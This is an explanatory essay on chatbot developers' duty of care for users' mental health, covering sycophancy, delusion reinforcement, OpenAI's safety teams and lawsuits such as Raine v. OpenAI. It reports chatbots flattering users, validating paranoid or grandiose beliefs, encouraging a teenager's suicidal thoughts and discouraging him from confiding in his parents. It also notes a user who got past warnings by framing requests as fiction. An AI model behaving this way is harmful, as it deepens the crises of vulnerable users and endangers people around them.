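# AI Developers' Duty of Care for Users' Mental Health: What Internal Safety Teams Are Expected to Do

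## Mental-health harms from chatbots and the company teams that deal with them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Their developers offer them as general assistants for work, study and search. People also talk to them about grief, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell companionship as their product. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 2% and 24% of use is for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. Even the low estimate means a great many people, because ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing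 MentalHealthBench* (2026).

Many users say chatbots help them. In studies that Dohnány and colleagues cite, users felt happier, valued advice that came without judgement, or thought less about suicide. Others have come to harm. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) counted nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, Character.AI and Google for wrongful death. These cases cannot show how often such crises happen or whether those involved would have fallen ill anyway, but they raise the question of what the companies owe them.

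A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to others. A shopkeeper, for example, owes one to customers crossing a wet floor. The shopkeeper is not liable for every fall, but must do what a reasonable shopkeeper would do, such as mopping up or putting out a sign. Lawyers call this measure the standard of care. At a chatbot developer, the equivalent precautions are mostly the work of staff who decide how the model should reply to someone in distress, test whether it replies that way, and step in when it doesn't.

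### Three kinds of harm

Many of the terms used publicly for this work come from OpenAI, which set out three areas of concern in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

The suicide and self-harm category covers conversations in which users show signs of thinking about, planning or intending to hurt themselves. Some signs are explicit, but others are so faint that they become clear only when several messages are read together.

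People with psychosis or mania may lose touch with reality. Someone in psychosis may have delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite evidence, or perceive things that are not there. In mania, mood and energy rise abnormally, often with little sleep and great confidence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. OpenAI began with these conditions because they are severe and relatively common as emergencies. It did not give depression its own heading because its suicide work already dealt with the most acute form.

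Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. Liking the product or using it every day does not by itself count.

One person may show all three, and OpenAI estimated that each occurs in a fraction of one per cent of weekly users. The company's standard pre-release safety tests covered only suicide and self-harm until October 2025, when it added the other two. A review in the journal npj Digital Medicine in August 2026 drew a much longer list of 22 types of harm from 119 papers, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The review acknowledged that nobody yet knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

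### How a chatbot may contribute

Explanations of these harms usually begin with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Sycophancy comes from training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have people rate its replies and then adjust it towards the kinds that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers want replies that serve the user over time, but people like to hear that they are right, so the ratings partly reflect how pleasing a reply is in the moment. Dohnány and colleagues call this gap proxy failure. There is good evidence for this part of the explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, staff traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges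 users had liked.

A chatbot's flattery is mostly harmless when it concerns a business plan, but it can cause harm when the user holds a paranoid or grandiose belief and the conversation continues. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are plotting against him, and it replies fluently and confidently as if the suspicion were reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes back with more conviction. Because a language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, his stronger statement shapes the next reply, which may go further than the last. Dohnány and colleagues call this loop bidirectional belief amplification and compare its extreme form to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for two people who share and strengthen a single delusion. They expect the loop to run faster in users who see the chatbot as a friend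 and in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

The loop is still a hypothesis. To investigate it, the same researchers had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user with a set level of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in one of six personas ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The two exchanged ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 simulations, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. We can learn from this how the model adapts to a paranoid partner, but little about people, since no person took part. Two of the researchers have seen similar cases among their own patients in UK clinics, but the whole group describes much of the proposal as speculative and does not know how common the loop is.

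Researchers can more easily measure how readily models go along with a delusion. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published tests of 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, in simulated chats with users in crisis. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the chats. The newest models ranged from roughly 2% to 36%. Transluce made many of its simulated users hard to handle, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Still, the fall is large, and the differences among the newest models suggest that developers have considerable control over the behaviour.

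OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's own rules. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a flaw. Tests that use only short simulated chats can miss the problem, because some real conversations run for days. In October 2025 OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in its own tests on a set of difficult long conversations. It later introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs over from one conversation to the next, and its own tests showed a 39% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases on its GPT-5.5 Instant model.

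Finally, time with a chatbot may replace time with people. A chatbot does not reject anyone and has no needs of its own, so a socially anxious person may come to prefer it and lose touch with the friends or relatives who would have questioned a strange idea. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more, and Dohnány and colleagues note that the most isolated participants drove the result.

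### Who does what inside a developer

Developers split this work among several groups, and the names and boundaries change often. OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented.

Safety researchers study how models behave and affect people, and devise training and tests. They work alongside what one might call a well-being team, meaning any group responsible for how a company's models affect users' mental health, whatever its official name. The team's main product is a description of a good reply. At OpenAI, much of this work fell to a research team called Model Policy. Its founder, Andrea Vallone, led research on how models should respond to signs of emotional dependency or mental-health struggles, and has since moved to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A separate OpenAI team, Model Behavior, is responsible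 for ChatGPT's tone.

Product policy staff write the rules for what users and outside developers may do with the model. In 2021, for instance, OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content after an internal argument about Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology.

Investigators look for misuse after a product is released, and human reviewers read conversations flagged by automated systems. What they find depends on what the company has told them to look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. That August its reviewers handled threats to other people, but OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing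 Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature under which reviewers' findings can now also lead to a notice to a friend or relative whom an adult user has nominated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team that reads such messages as a "tiny group" that cannot keep up.

A company's lawyers advise on liability, privacy and disclosure, and defend it when families sue. The preparedness team assesses whether a model's capabilities could cause catastrophic harm and what safeguards that requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for such risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of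 safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

### One concern, from first sign to decision

The history of ChatGPT's tendency to validate delusions shows how these groups interact in practice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed that history from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

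Concern about these harms dates back to at least 2020, when Replika's users were leaning on their companions for emotional support. That year, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of the replies were disturbing and detailed. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This matters when the legal duty concerns foreseeable harm.

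In March 2025, people emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The same month, the researchers published their findings on heavy users. They were considering a nudge to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The idea lapsed for months, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces a passage of the same article.

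By April, OpenAI staff were choosing between candidate updates to GPT-4o. One, known internally as HH, scored among the highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, people preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team then ran what the company calls a "vibe check" and found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. The team had no measurements to support this judgement because OpenAI's sycophancy tests were unfinished; Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures and released HH on 25 April.

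Users complained immediately, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw the new version. It restored the version from late March, which was also sycophantic, because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also sped up its sycophancy tests. In August, five months after the emails, it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more.

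The first warning arrived in an executive's inbox when no team was looking for it, and the people who spotted the fault before release did not have the authority to stop it. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Anyone inside the company who argues for a less agreeable chatbot is therefore arguing against a growth goal. OpenAI had written that August that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and its spokesperson speaks of "healthy engagement".

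### What "preparedness" covers

Altman suggested that preparedness work includes mental health when he named it in a December 2025 post advertising for a Head of Preparedness, but OpenAI's written rules define that work more narrowly. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be added to these, a risk must have a plausible causal path, be measurable, reach that level of severity, be impossible with older tools, and cause harm that is either immediate or irreversible.

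Mental-health harm fits these criteria badly. A product with a billion users could in principle contribute to thousands of injuries, but they would happen one person at a time, often over weeks, and the developer could change the model in the meantime. OpenAI notes in the framework that its other safety work covers harms that fall short of the criteria. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company also handles persuasion outside the framework. Persuasion is arguably the risk most similar to a chatbot's power to entrench a false belief.

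Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked area until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a "Critical" rating requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. Version 2 has no equivalent threshold for a model that reinforces delusions, so the authority to hold such a model back has to come from the ordinary safety tests or a broader reading of the preparedness job. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that two cybersecurity events had forced the decision.

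## Working out what the law of negligence asks of a developer

Anyone who sues for negligence in the United States has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts award damages for. The best-known suits over chatbots and mental health are American, and state law supplies most of the rules, so the details differ by state.

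*Raine v. OpenAI* puts nearly all of this in dispute. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from talking to his parents. They also allege that the company removed a safeguard that ended such conversations, instructed the model to assume good intentions, and did nothing when its monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

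OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere. It also said that he had got past its warnings by pretending to develop a fictional character and had broken its terms of use.

### Whether the developer owes a duty

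Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) takes this general rule from the Restatement of Torts, a respected summary of American case law. The law treats failing to rescue someone differently. A passer-by may legally ignore a drowning swimmer, but a lifeguard may not, because a lifeguard has what lawyers call a special relationship with the swimmers.

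A developer can therefore argue that its users were already in danger when they began using its product. The closest California precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which concerned a young man who killed himself after confiding in pastors at his church. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no legal duty to prevent suicide, partly because it feared that such a duty would stifle informal counselling.

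The plaintiffs answer that OpenAI made the danger worse. In the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), their lawyers blame ChatGPT's design, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery, and a tendency to prolong the conversation. If these features worsened a user's condition, OpenAI created part of the risk and owes the ordinary duty of care, regardless of the rule for pastors.

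The plaintiffs have the stronger case on whether developers owe users a duty of care. Developers choose the training that makes a model more or less flattering, and they had warnings from outside their companies. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot meant to help people with eating disorders, which its operators shut down after it told a person with anorexia how to cut calories.

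One American judge has let a claim of this kind go forward. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's argument that she had "not alleged a cognizable legal duty". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, dismissed Garcia's claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including wrongful death, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway found only that they could support the remaining claims.

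### Product or service, design or speech

Garcia and the Raines also sued under strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. In California, a plaintiff who shows that a design caused an injury can make the company prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody has good figures for the benefits or the risks, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose.

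Products are traditionally defined as tangible goods, and Character.AI argued that it provides a service. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it, so a missing age check could be a defect but a character's bleak opinion of life could not. In October 2023, a California judge handling suits against social media companies held that the platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs pursue negligence claims. A developer that persuades a court that its app is not a product may therefore still have to defend itself against a negligence claim.

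Character.AI's other defence was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awards. The company compared Garcia's suit to failed suits over music, films and video games. Conway was not persuaded at that early stage, writing in a passage quoted by Futurism that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". A company could still explain this in a later case, so Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents Garcia, goes too far when it summarises the ruling as a finding that chatbot output is not protected speech.

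A developer arguing that its model's replies are the company's own expression would probably point to the care its employees take in deciding what the model should tell someone in distress. The more care they take, the more the replies resemble the company's expression. But the same evidence ties the company more closely to a harmful reply.

### Breach and the price of a precaution

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for weighing a precaution against the risk it would reduce. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Judges usually tell jurors only that a defendant must act reasonably, but the formula helps show what that involves.

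Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and the loss from each death is $10 million. Leaving the safeguard out is negligent if it would avert five deaths a year, because PL is then $50 million, but not if it would avert only one, because PL is then $10 million. The threshold is two deaths a year, and a developer may have no idea whether the true number is above or below that.

Only the harm that the safeguard would avert counts here, and it is usually far less than the total harm among users. Developers' tests do not measure averted harm. For instance, OpenAI's reported 39% improvement in safe replies to suicide and self-harm cases does not show how many deaths it prevented. Staff therefore have to estimate the harm averted. If they see a 30% chance that the safeguard averts five deaths a year and a 70% chance that it averts none, PL is $15 million, and the formula does not require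 a $20 million safeguard.

Much of this difficulty goes away when a precaution is cheap. One that costs $500,000 a year is worth having if it averts more than one death every twenty years. A company that already runs a detector may be able to act on its most serious alerts for much less than retraining a model would cost, though reviewing them at ChatGPT's scale would not be trivial. The Raines' allegation about ignored flags could therefore hurt OpenAI more than their complaints about the model's character.

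The burden, B, includes burdens on users as well as the company's own spending. A safeguard that ends every conversation about suicide might save some people but cut off others whom the conversation was helping. Closer monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A developer that counts only its engineering budget will therefore adopt some safeguards that do more harm than good.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

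The plaintiff must next show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. OpenAI disputes this point by citing Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. His vulnerability is not a defence in itself, because defendants must take victims as they are. Someone who carelessly knocks over a person with brittle bones, for example, must pay for the whole fracture. But his parents still have to persuade a jury that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

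The chat logs are unusually good evidence of what happened because they preserve the conversation word for word, but they cannot show what the user would have done without it. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals suggests that the company took precautions, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger while the conversations went on.

Google has made a similar defence. Joel Gavalas sued it in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into delusions and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport before he killed himself (O'Brien, 2026). Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

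The family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, is suing OpenAI. In announcing the suit, their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) said that he had no history of mental-health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The group alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If he had no such history, that weakens the defence that earlier illness caused his death, but the absence of another known cause does not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

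Experts will also argue in court over whether chatbots can cause such harm at all. In suits over medicines and chemicals, plaintiffs often rely on studies that compare people who were exposed with people who were not. The evidence on chatbots still consists largely of individual cases, simulations and surveys, which can make a causal link plausible but do not quantify the risk.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act by the person who died, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or where the defendant's wrong produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. The second exception fits allegations that a chatbot induced psychosis. A more basic objection to the traditional rule is that if a developer's conduct is careless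 because it raises the risk of suicide, then a suicide is the expected result of that carelessness and should not break the chain. That reasoning seems sound where a chatbot encouraged the act, but weaker where it only failed to detect a hint.

Damage, the last element, is rarely in dispute after a death. The Raines claim funeral expenses and the financial support that Adam would have given them as an adult. Users who survive have a harder time, because courts have long been wary of compensating purely emotional harm. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued OpenAI in October 2026, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, which a doctor can diagnose. Someone who only drifted away from friends while talking to a chatbot would struggle to win any compensation. The threat of a negligence suit therefore gives developers much less reason to work on emotional reliance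 than on suicide or psychosis.

### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Connecticut, and then himself. He had believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT had told him his fears were justified. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The mother's case, in state court, is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, while the son's, in federal court, is about his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Adams never agreed to any terms of use and had no opportunity to stop the conversation.

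The usual starting point for such claims is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

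*Tarasoff* is hard to apply to a chatbot developer. The duty arises from a therapist's relationship with a patient and assumes that the therapist has heard the threat and can judge it. A developer has no such relationship with its users, and often no employee has read the message. But the developer holds the entire transcript and may have software that scans it for danger. Whether a company "knows" what only its software has detected is an open question. OpenAI takes a narrow view in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

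Adams's estate may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*. If ChatGPT strengthened her son's delusions about her, OpenAI's own conduct raised the risk to her, and the ordinary duty of care could cover her as it covers a pedestrian hit by a badly made car. Because the delusions were about her, the harm is also easier to foresee than an attack on strangers.

A third party can remove doubt about whether a company knew of a danger by telling it directly. In April 2026 a woman suing anonymously said that she was in immediate danger from an ex-boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), her lawyers claim negligent entrustment, which covers, for example, handing car keys to a person known to be drunk. OpenAI said that it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation; her lawyer said that it had refused to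 act for months. Much of the case may depend on when OpenAI learned of the danger. Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* that the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs.

### What the courts have decided so far

The reported rulings address procedure and whether plaintiffs have stated a valid claim, not who was at fault. Garcia's case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google settled with her and several other families in January 2026. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

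*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined it with the Adams estate's suit and ten others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, while the Raines and Adams's executor had opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Hill, Works and the Habib family expect to join the same proceeding. The suit by Soelberg's estate continues separately, because a federal judge refused in April to pause it while the state case went ahead.

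OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, writing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair, since a complaint is one side's account. Until courts rule, though, developers' staff must decide what is reasonable without a verdict. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) raises the possibility that rulings will become the de facto national standard.

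### How a well-being team changes its employer's position

Before a trial, each side must give the other relevant records, a process called discovery. A well-being team produces many such records, including test results, memos and counts of flagged conversations. In a coordinated proceeding, every plaintiff can use the same records.

Such records can show that the company foresaw the harm. Lawyers for the family of Zane Shamblin, one of the users in the coordinated cases, argue that OpenAI accumulated extensive information about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating them, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Gretchen Krueger's remark that some harm to users "was foreseen"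 would serve the same purpose. In California, a company that consciously disregards a known danger may also owe punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation.

Records can also help the defence. A memo that sets out a risk, compares several safeguards and explains the choice is good evidence of reasonable care, even if the choice turns out badly. A memo that recommends a safeguard is dangerous to the defence if nobody replies, or if the reply is about growth rather than the risk.

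A team may also create a legal duty by voluntarily offering a safeguard. Under the rule on negligent undertaking, a person who had no duty to provide a protective service must still provide it carefully once others depend on it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to a lighthouse in 1955. The Coast Guard did not have to operate one, but after leading sailors to rely on the light, it had to keep it working or warn them that it was out. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists negligent undertaking as a separate claim. Suppose a developer promises to alert parents when a teenager shows signs of crisis, and a mother stops checking on her son because she trusts the alert. If the alert fails through carelessness, she may have a claim that she would not have had without the promise. A plaintiff normally has to show such reliance, or that the careless service increased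 the danger. Developers can reduce the risk by accurately describing what a safeguard will miss.

Following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. Similarly, even if no developer tested its models in conversations lasting several days, a jury could find that all of them should have. A plaintiff has a stronger case when another developer has already taken the precaution. For example, Anthropic's 2022 sycophancy test shows that testing for sycophancy was feasible more than two years before OpenAI released an update without doing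 so.

Courts would have to use this material to define the reasonable AI developer, meaning a company with similar resources and knowledge that takes proper care. Mukherjee and Chang suggest looking at a system's safety architecture, the limits and checks its makers built into it, as a guide to the care they took. This gives courts something concrete to examine, but it can miss how the company managed the system, such as whether anyone had the authority to act when a check failed.

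### Whether the law rewards not looking

These rules seem to give companies a perverse incentive not to study their users' distress, because a company that does so creates evidence against itself.

Negligence law offers a partial answer, because it covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it did know. Courts generally expect manufacturers to keep up with expert knowledge of their products' dangers, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks that psychiatrists have described in print. The Hand formula supports the same conclusion if research counts as a precaution. The $20 million safeguard in the earlier example has a 30% chance of averting five deaths, so its expected benefit is $15 million, and without further evidence the company need not adopt it. A study that settled whether the safeguard works would have a 30% chance of leading the company to adopt it, for a net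 gain of $30 million ($50 million in averted losses minus the $20 million cost). The study is therefore worth up to $9 million, and under the formula a company that refuses to spend $1 million on it is negligent.

If a company makes a safety improvement after an injury, a plaintiff generally cannot use that improvement to prove that the company had been negligent, although California allows such evidence in strict liability cases.

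In practice, developers still have an incentive not to look for harm, because a plaintiff can read an internal memo to the jury but without one must hire experts to reconstruct what the company would have found. Benjamin Lange, a philosopher at LMU Munich, proposes a stronger duty in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). He argues that a developer does wrong if it fails to detect a growing pattern of harm that it could have detected, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. He reasons that a user reading one exchange at a time cannot see a drift that takes months, but the developer can see it across many users' conversations.

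He proposes four measures to meet this duty:

- monitoring across the user population for harms that build up over long use;
- alert thresholds set by users' interests and sensitive to gradual change as well as sudden crises;
- written plans for what happens after an alert, with escalation steps and named people responsible;
- independent review of the company's monitoring decisions and of its claims about cost.

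The last and most demanding measure is review by people who have no commercial tie to the developer, can see its data and cost models, and have the authority to publish what they find. In Lange's view, a company that calls monitoring too expensive but never lets such reviewers check that claim has not acted reasonably.

He also anticipates an obvious loophole, in which a developer could build its product so that it cannot detect harmful patterns and then cite users' privacy. Lange would accept this design if privacy were the true reason and reject it if the aim was to avoid knowing. That distinction is right in principle but hard to apply, since a company with both motives will record privacy as its reason. He also acknowledges a drawback of his proposal, which is that a developer must watch users more closely to detect what they miss.

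### Whether a developer can be a fiduciary

Lange derives the duty to know from the wider claim that developers are fiduciaries of their regular users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before their own. Lange assigns developers four fiduciary duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour) and places the duty to know under the duty of care.

For Lange, a person becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act in someone else's interest, where the other person reasonably relies on that undertaking. He accepts that control over someone's welfare is not enough, because employers have that over their workers without being their fiduciaries. He thinks developers give the undertaking through design. An assistant that expresses concern and remembers what a user confided invites the user to believe that it is acting for them, regardless of the terms of service. The invitation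 is strongest in companion apps, but he extends the argument to a general assistant that someone has customised and used for months.

The argument works best for those companion apps, which sell the appearance of devotion. It is less convincing for a general assistant, because a friendly manner is not obviously a promise to put the customer first, and people also customise and come to depend on ordinary software. Scale is also a problem. A trustee can consider what is good for a particular beneficiary, but a developer trains one model for many people whose interests conflict, such as a novelist who wants an uninterrupted dark scene and a reader in crisis who needs the interruption. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work. He also notes the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen's objections to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, including that the duty would be hard to enforce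 at scale and that the label could displace stronger regulation. He tries to avoid these objections by covering only extended use and by presenting his measures as rules for how companies organise themselves, not as grounds for individual lawsuits.

A developer could accept the duty to know without accepting the rest, since ordinary negligence law already supports much of that duty. Lange's duty of loyalty adds more. Under negligence law, a company may pursue growth as long as it takes reasonable care, and it pays damages only if someone is harmed. Under the duty of loyalty, a company is in breach if it lets its interest in retaining users shape how the model treats them, even if nobody is harmed. It must remove the conflict or, failing that, insulate decisions from it, for example by separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from those who design the model's behaviour. If it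 can do neither, it must stop the activity. Few consumer businesses could meet that standard, and a court that imposed it would be making new law.

Good faith could even obstruct safety work. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is better for them, though it expects to lose business as a result. He considers this a breach if existing users did not authorise the change, even if the developer is right that it benefits them. OpenAI's move to a model that validated users less looks much like his example. He does allow changes that the law requires or that protect minors and third parties, if the developer discloses them. A developer that wants to make its model safer for adults in crisis would therefore have a stronger defence under Lange's theory if a court had already held that negligence law requires the change.

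## Giving a team responsibility for mental-health risk

A developer that loses a negligence case pays damages no matter which employee was at fault. But to prevent the harm, particular employees have to notice the danger and have the authority to act on it. At OpenAI in the spring of 2025, executives had the worrying emails, researchers had the figures on heavy users, and the Model Behavior team had doubts about the new version of GPT-4o, but nobody was responsible for putting this information together. That December, the company advertised a position that seemed to include this responsibility.

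### The Head of Preparedness

Sam Altman announced on X on 27 December 2025 that OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness. He wrote that models were starting to present real challenges, including an effect on mental health that was "something we saw a preview of in 2025", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is hiring a new Head of Preparedness*. Reporters understood this effect to be part of the new head's job. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, listed users' mental health and cybersecurity among the areas where the hire would reduce harm.

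Altman's invitation to apply was narrower. In the passage Rogelberg quotes, Altman appeals to people who want to work on cybersecurity, the release of biological capabilities, and the safety of systems that can improve themselves. The Preparedness Framework already tracked all three. OpenAI's job listing, *Head of Preparedness*, is narrower still. Its only examples of major risk areas are cyber and bio, and it uses the words "mental health" only once, in describing staff benefits.

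The post paid a base salary of $555,000 plus equity and belonged to Safety Systems, the department that builds OpenAI's tests and safeguards. The person hired would lead a "small, high-impact team" and be directly responsible for capability tests, safeguards, and threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. They would also revise the framework as new risks emerged and ensure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". OpenAI asked for expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and listed biosecurity and deception by models as useful extras, but did not ask for a background in psychology or medicine.

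The duty concerning launch decisions would have been valuable for mental health. In April 2025, the staff who found HH too flattering had only an impression, while the case for launching it had performance figures. Someone whose results had to be considered in the decision would have been in a stronger position, although management could still have overruled them.

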